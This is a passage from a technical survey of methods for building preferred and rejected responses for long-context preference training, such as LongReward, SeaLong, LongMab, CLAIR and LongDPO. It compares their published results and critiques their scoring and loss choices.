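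LongPO would make the model worse at such a task. If the model translated one chunk for the preferred response and the whole document for the rejected one, the pair would train it to leave most of the document untranslated. The same problem arises with summarising a whole report or restoring the order of events in a novel, so a developer who wants to improve those skills needs another source of rejected responses.

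## Sampling several answers and scoring them

For tasks that need the whole document, the developer can give the model all of it, sample several answers with some randomness, score each one, and pair the best with the worst. Both responses then come from the same model and the same input, so they differ less in style than answers by two writers, but the hard part becomes scoring them well.

The number of samples matters because a useful pair needs a right answer and a wrong one. If each answer has an independent probability $q$ of being right, $m$ samples include both kinds with probability

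$$1-q^m-(1-q)^m.$$

If each answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the chance that ten samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer is 99.8% when $q$ is 50%, but only 40% when $q$ is 95%. With 32 samples, the 40% rises to 81%. A developer who always pairs the best and worst answers will therefore often pair two correct ones once the model is good at the task.

### LongReward's four scores

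*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) applied this recipe to documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model GLM-4 wrote a question about each document, sometimes a request for a summary. The policy answered each question ten times, and GLM-4 gave every answer four scores from 0 to 10. Each answer's reward is the average of its four scores.

| Score | What it measures | What the judge reads |
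|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Whether the answer does what the user asked | The question and the answer |
| Logicality | Whether the answer contradicts itself or reasons badly | The question and the answer |
| Faithfulness | Whether the document supports each factual sentence | One sentence and five retrieved passages of 128 tokens |
| Completeness | Whether the answer covers the relevant points | Notes on each 4,096-token piece of the document |

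The judge scores each answer without reading the whole document at once. To score faithfulness, it lists the factual sentences in the answer, and a search program retrieves passages for each. A sentence counts 1 if the passages support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 otherwise. The score is ten times the average. To score completeness, the judge takes notes on what is relevant to the question, one piece of the document at a time, and compares the answer with these notes. A 64,000-token document needs 16 rounds of note-taking, but the notes don't depend on the answer, so one set can be used for all ten answers.

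The two document-based scores catch different errors. Suppose an answer quotes the pressure limit in chapter 3 of a regulation but misses the lower limit in an annex. The faithfulness check may find the answer fully supported by chapter 3. The completeness check covers every piece of the document, so it is more likely to detect the omission.

However, averaging limits how much a small error lowers the reward. GLM-4 is instructed to count a sentence as partly supported when only minor parts conflict with the passages. If one of an answer's eight factual sentences gives a limit of 75 megapascals instead of 70, faithfulness may fall by only 0.625 points and the reward by 0.16. One extra point for helpfulness adds 0.25, so an answer with the wrong limit can become the preferred response because it sounds more helpful.

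### What LongReward improved

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned two base models, then trained them with DPO and a likelihood term. They compared LongReward with two other ways of building preference pairs. One used a reward model given only the question and the answer. The other used GLM-4's answer as the preferred response and the policy's own answer as the rejected one. GPT-4o rated the trained models' summaries and their answers to questions about documents.

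| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| DPO, reward model that ignores the document | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| DPO, GLM-4's answer against the policy's own | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| DPO, LongReward | 59.9 | 62.1 |

LongReward came first on both models. The reward model that doesn't use the document achieved only a quarter of LongReward's gain on Llama but about 60% on GLM-4-9B, so most of the improvement on GLM-4-9B did not require using the document to judge answers. More than half of LongReward's gain on Llama came from questions about several documents, where the score rose from 44.5 to 55.8.

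To check the scores against human judgement, the researchers also labelled 464 pairs of answers by hand and measured how often each method picked the same answer. LongReward matched the human label in 66.2% of pairs and the reward model in 58.3%. When GLM-4 was given the whole document and compared the two answers directly, it matched in only 57.1%. Breaking the task into parts thus raised the same judge's agreement with humans by nine points. Removing either faithfulness or completeness lowered agreement to 57.8%, about the level of the reward model, which isn't given the document. Removing helpfulness or logicality lowered it by three to four points.

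Labels with an accuracy of 66% would preserve about a third of the gradient that perfect labels would give. The training labels were probably more accurate than that, because the best and worst of ten answers should be easier to tell apart than two arbitrary ones. GLM-4 is an old judge, and the judges of 2026 do much better on long inputs, so splitting up the task may help them less.

Two of the researchers compared answers to 50 questions without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the LongReward-trained Llama's answer in 54% of cases and the fine-tuned Llama's in 8%. The improvement in accuracy was less clear. Llama's answers became more complete, with 32.9 separate facts on average, up from 21.8, and the share that the document supported rose from 91.9% to 92.9%. But these figures also imply slightly more unsupported facts per answer, about 2.3, up from 1.8. For GLM-4-9B, the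 number rose from about 1.6 to 1.8.

### SeaLong: agreement among the samples

The judge is the expensive part of LongReward, which needs tens of calls for each question and answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve in Long-context Reasoning*, do without one. Their method, SeaLong, assumes that correct lines of reasoning resemble each other more than incorrect ones do. The model answers a question 32 times, and a separate embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, $e_i$, that represents its meaning. The score of an answer is its average similarity to all $N$ answers:

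$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e_i\cdot e_j.$$

The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred response, and a randomly chosen low-scoring one becomes the rejected response.

Li and colleagues tested this score on MuSiQue, the set of multi-step questions that SoLoPO also used. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a measure called substring match. With 16 samples, the answer with the highest agreement was correct 56.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the answer the model itself rated highest and 50.5% for a random sample.

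Training on about 2,000 pairs with ORPO raised average substring match on five sets of questions from 50.8 to 55.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.0 to 51.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning Llama on the preferred responses alone gave 52.4, so the rejected responses seem to have added 2.6 points.

Scoring answers by agreement fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the model overlooks a tank's repair in 20 of 32 attempts and answers "70 megapascals", while the other 12 give the correct limit of 55. The 20 wrong answers resemble each other, so SeaLong will probably choose one of them as the preferred response and may reject a correct one. Long documents make this more likely if the model tends to miss the same passage each time. SeaLong also compares the whole explanation, so two answers that differ only in the final figure can get nearly the same score. Li and colleagues measured how often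 the top answer was correct, but not how often the rejected one was wrong.

### LongFaith: answers with cited evidence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LongFaith*, use questions with known answers and marked evidence. They give a model the question, the supporting passages and the correct answer, and tell it to explain the answer step by step with numbered citations. The result is the preferred response. The rejected responses come from the same model with something missing:

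- The first kind has citations, but the model must work out the answer from all the passages.
- The second has the answer and the evidence, but no citations.
- The third has the answer, but neither evidence nor citations.

The policy trains on all of them after the same 20 passages.

Of the three kinds of rejected response, only the first is likely to end in a wrong answer. One example question asks when Scotland colonised the country containing the town of Alanje, and the correct answer is 1698. The first rejected response gives 1903. The second gives 1698 with sound reasoning and differs from the preferred response mainly in its lack of citations. The third also gives 1698, but after a muddled argument about Loughborough and Spain. The three kinds of pair therefore train the model, respectively, to get the answer right, to cite, and to argue from the passages. The first effect is the least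 certain, because nobody checked whether the first kind of response was actually wrong.

Rejecting correct answers did no visible harm in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.9% exact matches on three sets of multi-step questions after fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. It averaged 51.0% to 51.5% when training also used one kind of rejected response, and 54.7% when it used all three kinds. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment, however, DPO with correct answers as the rejected responses lowered accuracy. The training loss may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used ORPO with a weight of 0.1 on the preference term, so the likelihood term had most of the influence on training.

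They also retrained Llama on the SeaLong data, and this time the rejected responses did not help. Substring match averaged 62.8 over eight test sets with the rejected responses and 63.4 without them.

### LongMab: searching for useful chunks

*Chunks as Arms* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongMab, which samples answers by giving the model a few chunks of the document at a time and learns which chunks lead to good answers. LOGO also varies the chunks, but it chooses them by counting shared names.

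The search borrows a rule for multi-armed bandits, the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best with trying the others. In LongMab, each chunk is a machine, or "arm". At step $t$, chunk $i$ gets an upper-confidence score of

$$U_i=\mu_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is its estimated reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the method has selected it, and $\alpha$ sets how much to explore. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The square root is a bonus for chunks that the method has rarely tried.

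The method selects the highest-scoring chunks, has the model answer from them, and compares its final answer with the reference answer. The reward is the average of substring match and F1. F1 combines precision, the share of words in the final answer that also appear in the reference, with recall, the share of reference words that appear in the final answer. Unlike substring match, F1 penalises extra words.

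Suppose the regulation about tank T-7 has four chunks, the method selects two at a time, and $\alpha=1$. The numbers below are invented. At the ninth step, the scores are:

| Chunk | Estimated reward | Times selected | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit of 70 megapascals at approval | 0.60 | 5 | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| 2. Limit of 55 megapascals since the repair | 0.70 | 7 | 0.79 | 1.49 |
| 3. Tanks at another plant | 0.20 | 3 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
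| 4. Ear protection | 0.10 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.20 |

The method selects chunks 4 and 1, although chunk 2 has the highest estimated reward. The model answers "70 megapascals". Substring match is 0, but F1 is 0.5 because one of the two words is right, so the reward is 0.25. Chunk 4's average rises to 0.175 and chunk 1's falls to 0.54. At the tenth step, the method selects chunks 4 and 2, and the model probably gets the answer right. Chunk 4 then receives credit for an answer it contributed nothing to, and correcting this takes further steps.

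The printed update rule divides by the step number instead of the number of times the chunk has been selected. In the example, chunk 4 would rise only to 0.117, because the rule weights the chunk's old average as if it came from eight trials instead of one. Anyone reimplementing the method should probably divide by the number of selections.

Duan and colleagues run 30 steps, each with four chunks of 1,500 tokens, then pair the answers with the highest and lowest rewards for DPO. They get a first estimate for each chunk by showing the model the context and the correct answer, having it write out the evidence, and measuring how similar the chunk is to that text. Each step covers between three eighths and three quarters of the context, which is 8,000 to 16,000 tokens long. A 100,000-token document would have 67 chunks, and 30 steps would select each fewer than twice on average, so the search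 would depend mostly on the first estimates.

### The methods side by side

Duan and colleagues compared the methods on five sets of questions. Each pair of numbers gives average substring match and F1.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, substring | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, substring | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.23 | 41.03 | 32.03 | 33.29 |
| Fine-tuning on LongMab's preferred responses | 32.95 | 40.48 | 31.82 | 38.38 |
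| LongReward | 34.34 | 39.89 | 34.51 | 33.69 |
| SeaLong | 33.58 | 42.04 | 36.71 | 26.56 |
| LOGO | 34.13 | 42.69 | 34.43 | 37.92 |
| LongFaith | 34.79 | 43.15 | 34.85 | 34.19 |
| LongMab | 40.95 | 47.43 | 37.06 | 42.26 |

LongMab has the highest average in every column, although its lead over SeaLong in substring match on Qwen is only 0.35 points. The second row shows fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, a baseline that the LOGO experiments lacked. This did not help Llama, whereas DPO with the same preferred responses and the rejected ones raised both measures by more than six points. This is good evidence that the comparison between the two responses is useful for training, though the two runs also used different losses.

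The comparison in the table is not entirely fair to the other methods. When LongMab builds its training data, it scores answers with the same two measures used in the test, and all the test questions have short factual answers. LongReward selects for helpful and complete answers, qualities that neither measure captures. Its pairs also came from different documents and models than LongMab's. A comparison on summaries could rank the methods quite differently.

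LongMab also trains on the training set of MuSiQue, one of the five tests. Without that test, its gain on Llama shrinks from 7.7 to 5.5 points in substring match and from 6.4 to 4.1 in F1. Training on MuSiQue does not explain LongMab's lead over SeaLong and LongFaith, which also train on it.

The gains were smaller on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where LongMab added 1.5 points in substring match and 2.6 in F1. On a separate test with contexts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, LongMab raised Llama's F1 from 22.0 to 26.3, about the same as LongFaith's 26.2.

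### Why SeaLong's two scores diverge

With SeaLong, Qwen2.5-7B's substring match rose from 32.03 to 36.71, but its F1 fell from 33.29 to 26.56. The cause is probably verbosity, since a longer response has more chances to contain the right words. If the reference answer has three words and the model's final answer is a twelve-word sentence that includes them, substring match is 1 but F1 is 0.4.

Yang and colleagues favour this explanation. One of their questions asks for the first elected president of a country, and the correct answer is Gabriel Narutowicz. The SeaLong-trained model mentions him but gives János Áder as its final answer, and substring match counts the response as correct.

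However, the measured lengths do not fit a general increase in verbosity. Li and colleagues found that SeaLong training changed Qwen2.5-7B's average output from 375 tokens to 371. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, SeaLong's outputs were only 3% longer than LongFaith's, but its F1 on MuSiQue was half of LongFaith's. The large fall also occurred on only one of the four models that Duan and colleagues tested, and SeaLong raised F1 slightly on Llama and Qwen3-8B.

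Answer format is a more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues compute F1 only on the text after "The answer is", the wording LongFaith's training responses use at the end. Duan and colleagues ask for a separate answer field. Both teams tested a LongReward-trained Llama on MuSiQue questions from the same benchmark. Substring match was similar, at 37.5 for Yang and 40.5 for Duan, but F1 was 0.0 for Yang and 41.4 for Duan. A model that mentions the right answer in more than a third of cases cannot get an F1 of zero unless the scoring program fails to find its final answers.

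SeaLong's fall in F1 on Qwen may have a similar cause, or the model may have written full sentences in the answer field. Reading a hundred of its outputs would show which. Until someone does, the fall in F1 and the rise in substring match are both weak evidence about whether SeaLong made the model better or worse at reading.

### What the bandit adds

Duan and colleagues also replaced parts of LongMab one at a time. "Full context" in the table is the usual method, where the model answers from the whole input.

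| Source of the responses | Llama-3.1-8B, substring | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, substring | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit for both | 40.95 | 47.43 | 37.06 | 42.26 |
| Bandit without first estimates | 37.01 | 45.48 | 36.81 | 39.95 |
| Random chunks for rejected only | 37.86 | 42.93 | 34.49 | 40.27 |
| Random chunks for preferred only | 34.95 | 45.73 | 34.45 | 39.13 |
| Random chunks for both | 35.78 | 44.19 | 34.74 | 38.76 |
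| Full context | 35.90 | 45.09 | 33.05 | 39.47 |

On Llama, the ordinary recipe beat LongReward, SeaLong, LOGO and LongFaith on both measures. On Qwen, it beat them in F1 but not in substring match. It also accounts for about two thirds of LongMab's F1 gain on both models, so much of LongMab's advantage may come from checking answers against a reference, which doesn't require a bandit. Answering from random chunks was no better overall than answering from the full context.

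The bandit's own contribution is clearest in substring match, where it added five points on Llama and four on Qwen. Its advantage in F1 is less certain. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 or 2 lowered Llama's F1 to 45.1 and 44.2 respectively, no better than the ordinary recipe. Selecting three or five chunks instead of four gave 44.9 and 45.4. The published settings scored highest in each of these tests, which used the same questions as the main comparison, so some of the F1 lead may be luck.

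In the third row, taking rejected responses from random chunks made both models worse than taking them from chunks that the bandit selected. This may be because an error made despite good evidence is more plausible, and so more useful to train against, than one made because the evidence was missing. The preferred responses also matter, and whether they matter more than the rejected ones on Llama depends on which of the two measures is used. The paper's text says that using random chunks for only the rejected responses is consistently better than using them for both preferred and rejected responses, but this doesn't hold in two of the four columns.

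More sampling also had mixed effects. Llama trained on the pairs from four steps had an F1 of 46.4, one point below its score after 30 steps. Substring match rose from 36.0 to 41.0 over the same range. A developer with a small budget could stop early and lose little in F1.

### Which wrong answer to reject

When several samples are wrong, the DPO baseline in *Beyond Reasoning* rejects the most frequent wrong answer rather than choosing by lowest score. Suppose the correct limit for the tank is 55 megapascals, and 16 sampled answers give "70 megapascals" eight times, "55 megapascals" five times and "90 megapascals" three times. The method rejects "70 megapascals", the mistake that users are most likely to see. SeaLong would probably use that same answer as the preferred response, because it agrees with the most other samples.

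There is little evidence for using the most frequent answer as the rejected response. On three sets of factual questions, DPO raised accuracy by about one point on average across three models, compared with ten points for reinforcement learning. The experiment did not compare this choice with other rejected answers, so its results do not show whether it was a good one. The questions also came without documents. Only the rejected response was sampled, since the preferred response was the reference answer. Counting answers is easy when they are names or numbers, but it is unclear how to count summaries that share an error.

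Another option is to keep a pair only if the two scores differ by some minimum. This matters more as the number of samples grows, because choosing the highest and lowest scores also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose ten answers are equally good and the judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 1.5 points on average, or about two points with 32 answers. A minimum gap smaller than that removes few meaningless pairs. The developer can estimate the noise by having the judge score the same answer several times.

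A coarse scale makes such a filter hard to use. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese language models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, each with its own preference dataset. For the fine-tuning data, the open model gpt-oss-120b rated answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only those with full marks on all five. At the highest reasoning setting, 95,585 answers to the 105,120 prompts from one source passed. A judge that gives full marks this often can remove bad answers, but if it scored preference samples similarly, most pairs would be ties. The gpt-oss model also wrote the answers, which may have raised the marks.

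Selecting pairs by score gap does not correct the judge's consistent biases. If the judge favours long answers, the pairs with the widest gaps may be those that differ most in length. Limiting the ratio between the two lengths removes the extreme cases, but a dataset in which every preferred response is 30% longer than the rejected one passes a limit of 1.5 unchanged.

Yang and colleagues report that, among existing datasets, preferred responses are on average 15% longer than rejected ones in LongFaith, 2% longer in SeaLong and 5% shorter in LongReward. All three datasets would pass most limits on the length ratio. It is more informative to check how often the preferred response is the longer one. If that share is far from half, the developer can drop or reweight pairs until it is close to half.

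## Editing answers and locating the error

A developer who samples answers from the model gets errors that the model makes, but somebody has to find them. If the developer instead edits an error into a correct answer, they know where it is, and the two answers can be almost identical in length and style. The open questions are how large the error should be and whether it resembles a mistake the model would make.

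### How much to corrupt

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) builds such pairs for summarising news articles by corrupting a reference summary in two steps. First, a program finds the named entities, and a language model replaces them with close but false values. Then Llama-3.1-8B paraphrases part of the summary and adds information that the article does not contain. It rewrites one sentence at the low level of corruption, and half or all of the sentences at the high level.

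They trained small Qwen2.5 models with DPO, then had GPT-4o split each new summary into statements and count how many the article supports. The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

| Rejected summaries | Share of statements supported |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| False entities only | 0.71 |
| False entities, low paraphrasing | 0.77 |
| False entities, high paraphrasing | 0.71 |
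| False entities, both levels | 0.74 |

Mild corruption worked best, but the differences may be noise. In the appendix, the score of 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04, and plain supervised fine-tuning scores 0.75 instead of 0.73. The advantage over fine-tuning also shrank to two points at 1.5 billion parameters and vanished at 3 and 7 billion. This is partly because there was little room left to improve. The 7-billion-parameter model already scores 0.96, and summaries in which human annotators found no hallucination average 0.97 on the same measure.

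*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for a moderate amount of corruption. It introduces errors during generation instead of editing a finished text. A fine-tuned model that is given the source normally generates each token, but with probability $\alpha$ the token comes from a second model that isn't given the source. The resulting text is fluent but drifts toward whatever usually follows the preceding words. This text is the rejected response, and the reference text is the preferred one.

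With a small $\alpha$, the rejected texts were so close to the references that DPO lowered the probability of both, and the model began to repeat itself. With a large $\alpha$, the rejected texts were easy to tell apart from the references, and the model performed about the same as it had after supervised fine-tuning. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. On summaries of medical articles, the method raised Llama-2-7B's score on an automatic test of support by the source from 46.9 to 58.2. An older method that masks and regenerates relations and entities scored 45.6, but it also uses a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of error.

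### One rejected summary or three

Lakara and colleagues also tested whether several corrupted versions of a summary work better than one. They made three for each reference summary, with one sentence, half of the sentences or all of them paraphrased, and used them in three ways:

- Sep-DPO treats them as three ordinary pairs.
- Add-DPO averages the three rewards inside the DPO loss.
- PL-DPO uses the softmax loss already familiar from recommendation systems.

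On the smallest model, these scored 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73, against 0.77 for DPO with a single rejected summary. Lakara and colleagues conclude that "less is more", but LOGO's scores rose with the number of rejected responses.

The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because the extra summaries were also more heavily corrupted. High paraphrasing did harm even with one rejected response, so the drop to 0.74 may be due to how heavily the summaries were corrupted rather than how many there were. Three mildly corrupted summaries would be a fairer test. The printed formula for Add-DPO also divides the sum of three rewards by four, so the policy can reduce the loss a little by making all four summaries more probable, including the false ones.

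### Improving a weak answer instead

Editing can also produce the preferred response. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) have the model write an answer, then ask GPT-4-turbo to improve it with as few changes as possible. The original answer is the rejected response and the revision is the preferred one, a method they call CLAIR. In their example, a table lists five restaurants, three of them in Paris, but the model's answer counts only two in Paris. The revision corrects the count and keeps the answer's outline.

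The main advantage of this method over corrupting a good answer is that the errors are the model's own. But the revisions are less minimal than the name suggests. The reviser also had instructions to make answers clearer and more engaging, and the restaurant revision adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. On average, the two answers in a pair share 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two answers sampled from the same model and 24% for an answer by the model and an unrevised one by GPT-4-turbo.

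The same paper introduces losses that control each response's probability separately. With $r$ as the DPO reward, the one suited to this data is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\bigl(r(y_w)\bigr)+\sigma\bigl(r(y_l)\bigr).$$

Unlike DPO, APO-zero separately rewards raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering the probability of the rejected one. A second version, APO-down, is designed to lower both probabilities, for cases where the model already writes better answers than the preferred ones in the data.

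The table shows how much Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained on two sets of questions from MixEval-Hard, a general benchmark, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Preferred response | Loss | June 2024 questions | August 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better of two sampled answers | DPO | +4.00 | +5.20 |
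| Better of two sampled answers | APO-zero | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | DPO | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | APO-zero | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The clearest result is that preference training with revisions beat training with unrevised answers from the same strong model by at least five points in every comparison. Fine-tuning on the unrevised answers alone gained 2.45 and 5.05 points, so the answers themselves were not bad. The harm came from contrasting them with answers that differed in many irrelevant ways. The advantage of revision over ordinary sampling is much less certain. With APO-zero, revision was ahead by three points on the June questions and 0.6 on the August ones, but with DPO it was behind on both. All prompts and responses were cut to 512 tokens, so none of these comparisons tested long documents.

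Later work gives a reason to improve answers rather than damage them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that DPO's performance depends mostly on the quality of the preferred response and less on the rejected one. Revising an answer improves the preferred response, while corrupting a good answer leaves it unchanged.

Very small edits are risky in either direction. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, warns that DPO can make preferred responses less probable when the two responses barely differ. The model's developers used DPOP, which penalises a drop in that probability, and kept pairs whose scores were far enough apart. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits did not predict the drop, so developers should monitor the preferred response's probability instead of relying on edit distance.

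### What one altered figure penalises

Suppose a model answers a question about tank T-7 in five sentences of 20 tokens each. The first sentence gives the original limit of 70 megapascals. The third gives the limit since the repair, 55 megapascals, with "55" as the sentence's 18th token. The fifth states that the repair lowered the limit by 15 megapascals. To make the rejected response, the developer changes only the 55 to 70.

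Under DPO, the gradients from the 57 tokens before the figure cancel, but those from the 42 identical tokens after it only partly cancel. The table compares this pair with one whose rejected answer was sampled separately and has the same wrong figure but shares almost no wording with the correct answer.

| Rejected response and loss | Tokens pushed down in true sentences | Tokens pushed down in the false sentence |
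|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer, whole-answer loss | 80 | 20 |
| Edited answer, whole-answer loss | 40, partly offset | 3 |
| Sampled answer, loss on the false sentence only | 0 | 20 |
| Edited answer, both cut after the third sentence | 0 | 3 |

Editing therefore removes most of the unwanted penalty on true statements, which lowered accuracy in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments. But the last two sentences of the answer still cause a problem, because the edited answer says that the limit was 70, that it is still 70, and that the repair lowered it by 15. The policy can detect this contradiction without using the document. If it lowers the log-probability of each of the last 40 tokens by 0.2 after the wrong figure and leaves them unchanged after the right one, the reward margin reaches 0.8 with $\beta=0.1$, even if the figure 70 becomes no less likely.

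Cutting both answers after the false sentence closes this loophole. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead keeps the full answers and masks parts of the loss, so that training does not punish correct sentences in the rejected response or reward false ones in the preferred response. This makes ordinary sampled answers usable, as in the third row, if there is a way to label each sentence as correct or false.

### Sharing everything up to the faulty sentence

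Researchers can get the benefit of a located error without inventing the error. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *HII-DPO* for models that describe images. They remove a typical object from a photograph, such as the sink from a kitchen, and keep the edited pictures for which the model still mentions the missing object at least half of the time. The model then describes each picture sentence by sentence. From the same opening, it produces one sentence that mentions only visible objects and another that mentions something absent, and an object detector classifies them. The first becomes the preferred response and the second the rejected one.

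Both sentences come from the model, so the mistake is natural, and it starts at a known place. On a 7-billion-parameter model, HII-DPO reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 4.0%. SENTINEL, the earlier method from which Yang and colleagues took the shared openings, reduced it to 5.5%. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 46.0% to 6.7% with ordinary DPO on full answers, 4.5% with SENTINEL and 2.9% with HII-DPO. Most of the improvement therefore did not require shared openings, and because the methods used different data, it is unclear how much of the rest came from shared openings.

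For documents, the developer would need a substitute for the object detector. Checking one sentence against retrieved passages, as LongReward does, is the obvious candidate and is easier than judging two full answers. But this check cannot catch omissions, so the developer would need pairs that compare complete answers as well as sentence-level pairs.

### When the output is long

Locating the error matters more as answers get longer. If a 10,000-token report is labeled as a whole, one false sentence of 20 tokens is 0.2% of the labeled text. *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for models that write long texts from short prompts. It divides the writing into steps of up to 2,048 tokens and builds pairs of alternative next steps.

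The search works as follows:

1. The model writes four candidate continuations of the text so far.
2. Llama-3.1-70B scores each on seven criteria, from 1 to 5, and averages the scores.
3. The search visits the candidates in order of an upper-confidence score, like the one LongMab uses to choose chunks.
4. Before accepting a candidate, the larger model checks it against a memory of facts from the earlier steps, and skips it if the two conflict.
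5. The best consistent candidate becomes the preferred step, and a random sibling becomes the rejected one.
6. The larger model extracts the facts in the accepted step, drops those that contradict its own knowledge, and adds the rest to the memory.

The tree is at most four steps deep. If a preferred step's average score is 2.5 or less, the larger model critiques it, using a sibling that did better on some criterion as an example, and the original model rewrites the step. Training then applies the DPO loss to the two steps, with the prompt and all earlier steps as their shared prefix.

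Ping and colleagues tested two models that already specialised in long writing. GPT-4o rated the quality of the texts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| DPO on full texts | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Stepwise pairs without critiques | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Stepwise pairs, model's own critiques | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Stepwise pairs, larger model's critiques | 88.2 | 88.4 |

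Critiques account for most of the gain. Without them, the search and stepwise training together beat ordinary DPO by only 0.6 points on Llama and by almost nothing on Qwen. The critiques improve only the preferred response, so this agrees with the finding that the preferred response's quality matters most. On a second benchmark, training with the stepwise loss scored one to two points higher on each measure than training on the same pairs with the ordinary loss.

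Stepwise training also seems to do less harm to general knowledge. Ordinary DPO cut Qwen's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 74.2 to 63.7, while LongDPO left it at 74.3. The two runs used different pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The evidence that the memory helps is weak. The trained Qwen model scored 73.7 on a set of fact-checking tasks with the memory and 72.3 without it, compared with 72.9 before training. Those tasks measure how well a model checks claims, not whether its own long texts are consistent.

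LongDPO locates errors only roughly. A false sentence of 20 tokens is only 1% of a full-length step, and the rejected step is a randomly chosen sibling that may contain no error. A developer who wants to correct individual figures would need much shorter steps and many more judgements.

### Corrupting the instruction

An earlier project, *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024), avoided rejected long texts by altering the instructions instead. It collected 20,000 human-written texts of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 words. For each text, GPT-4-turbo wrote an instruction that the text could have answered, with about ten constraints, and then changed the constraints slightly so that the text no longer met them. For a first-person story, for example, the altered constraint might ask for the third person.

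Their loss, I-ORPO, compares the same text $y$ under the correct instruction $x_w$ and the corrupted one $x_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y\mid x_w)}{\text{odds}(y\mid x_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}.$$

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The derivation of DPO does not allow two different prompts in one pair, but ORPO, which Pham and colleagues adapted, does.

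With one constraint per instruction, the I-ORPO model gave the text a higher probability under the correct instruction than under an incorrect one in 98.4% of cases, against 81.2% for a model with supervised fine-tuning only. This advantage is unsurprising because I-ORPO training uses the same format. In the texts they wrote, the two models satisfied almost the same share of constraints, 68% and 67%. Two annotators compared 30 pairs of these texts and preferred the I-ORPO version for coherence 72% of the time. The method seems to have improved coherence more than adherence to the instruction, but the sample is small.

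Corrupting the input can also penalise correct text. If only one of an instruction's ten constraints changes, the response still satisfies the other nine, but training makes it less probable under the whole altered instruction. Pham and colleagues limited each training instruction to a single constraint to reduce this noise. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with images when they trained a model to assign a lower probability to a description when an object was missing from the picture. Hallucinations fell from 5.5% to 1.5% of descriptions, but scores on four general tests dropped by 0.4 to 1.4 points, which they attribute partly to penalising details that were still true of the altered picture.

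### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

The main objection to editing is that the model may learn to avoid the editor's mistakes and keep making its own. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) describes the equivalent risk for hallucination detectors. It distinguishes natural errors, which arise in ordinary use, from semi-natural errors, which a researcher provokes (for example, by withholding the context), and synthetic errors, which somebody inserts. Synthetic errors can carry traces of the procedure that made them, so a detector that does well on them may fail on natural ones. By this classification, LOGO's rejected responses are semi-natural and TrueBrief's are synthetic. *Mycelium* studies detection, not training, and does not measure how much performance detectors lose.

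Code completion is an example of the gap. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes training a model on false completions that strong models wrote on request, in four categories. The fine-tuned model got more than 60% of completions exactly right on a benchmark with the same four categories, but about 4% on completions from real developers' edits, up from 0.2%. The second test is also harder because many of its completions need longer insertions, so poor transfer doesn't account for the whole difference. But the paper acknowledges that its categories miss common mistakes such as off-by-one errors, which are close to the kind of slip that matters in a regulation.

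In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which tested audio reasoning, invented wrong explanations worked better than wrong explanations sampled from the model. One reason was that sampling produced fewer usable examples, since the model had to get the question wrong and also write out its reasoning. The invented explanations were much less probable than the sampled ones under the original model, but the gap was small after supervised fine-tuning. The result therefore supports using invented errors mainly when sampled ones are scarce and earlier training has made the invented ones reasonably probable under the model.

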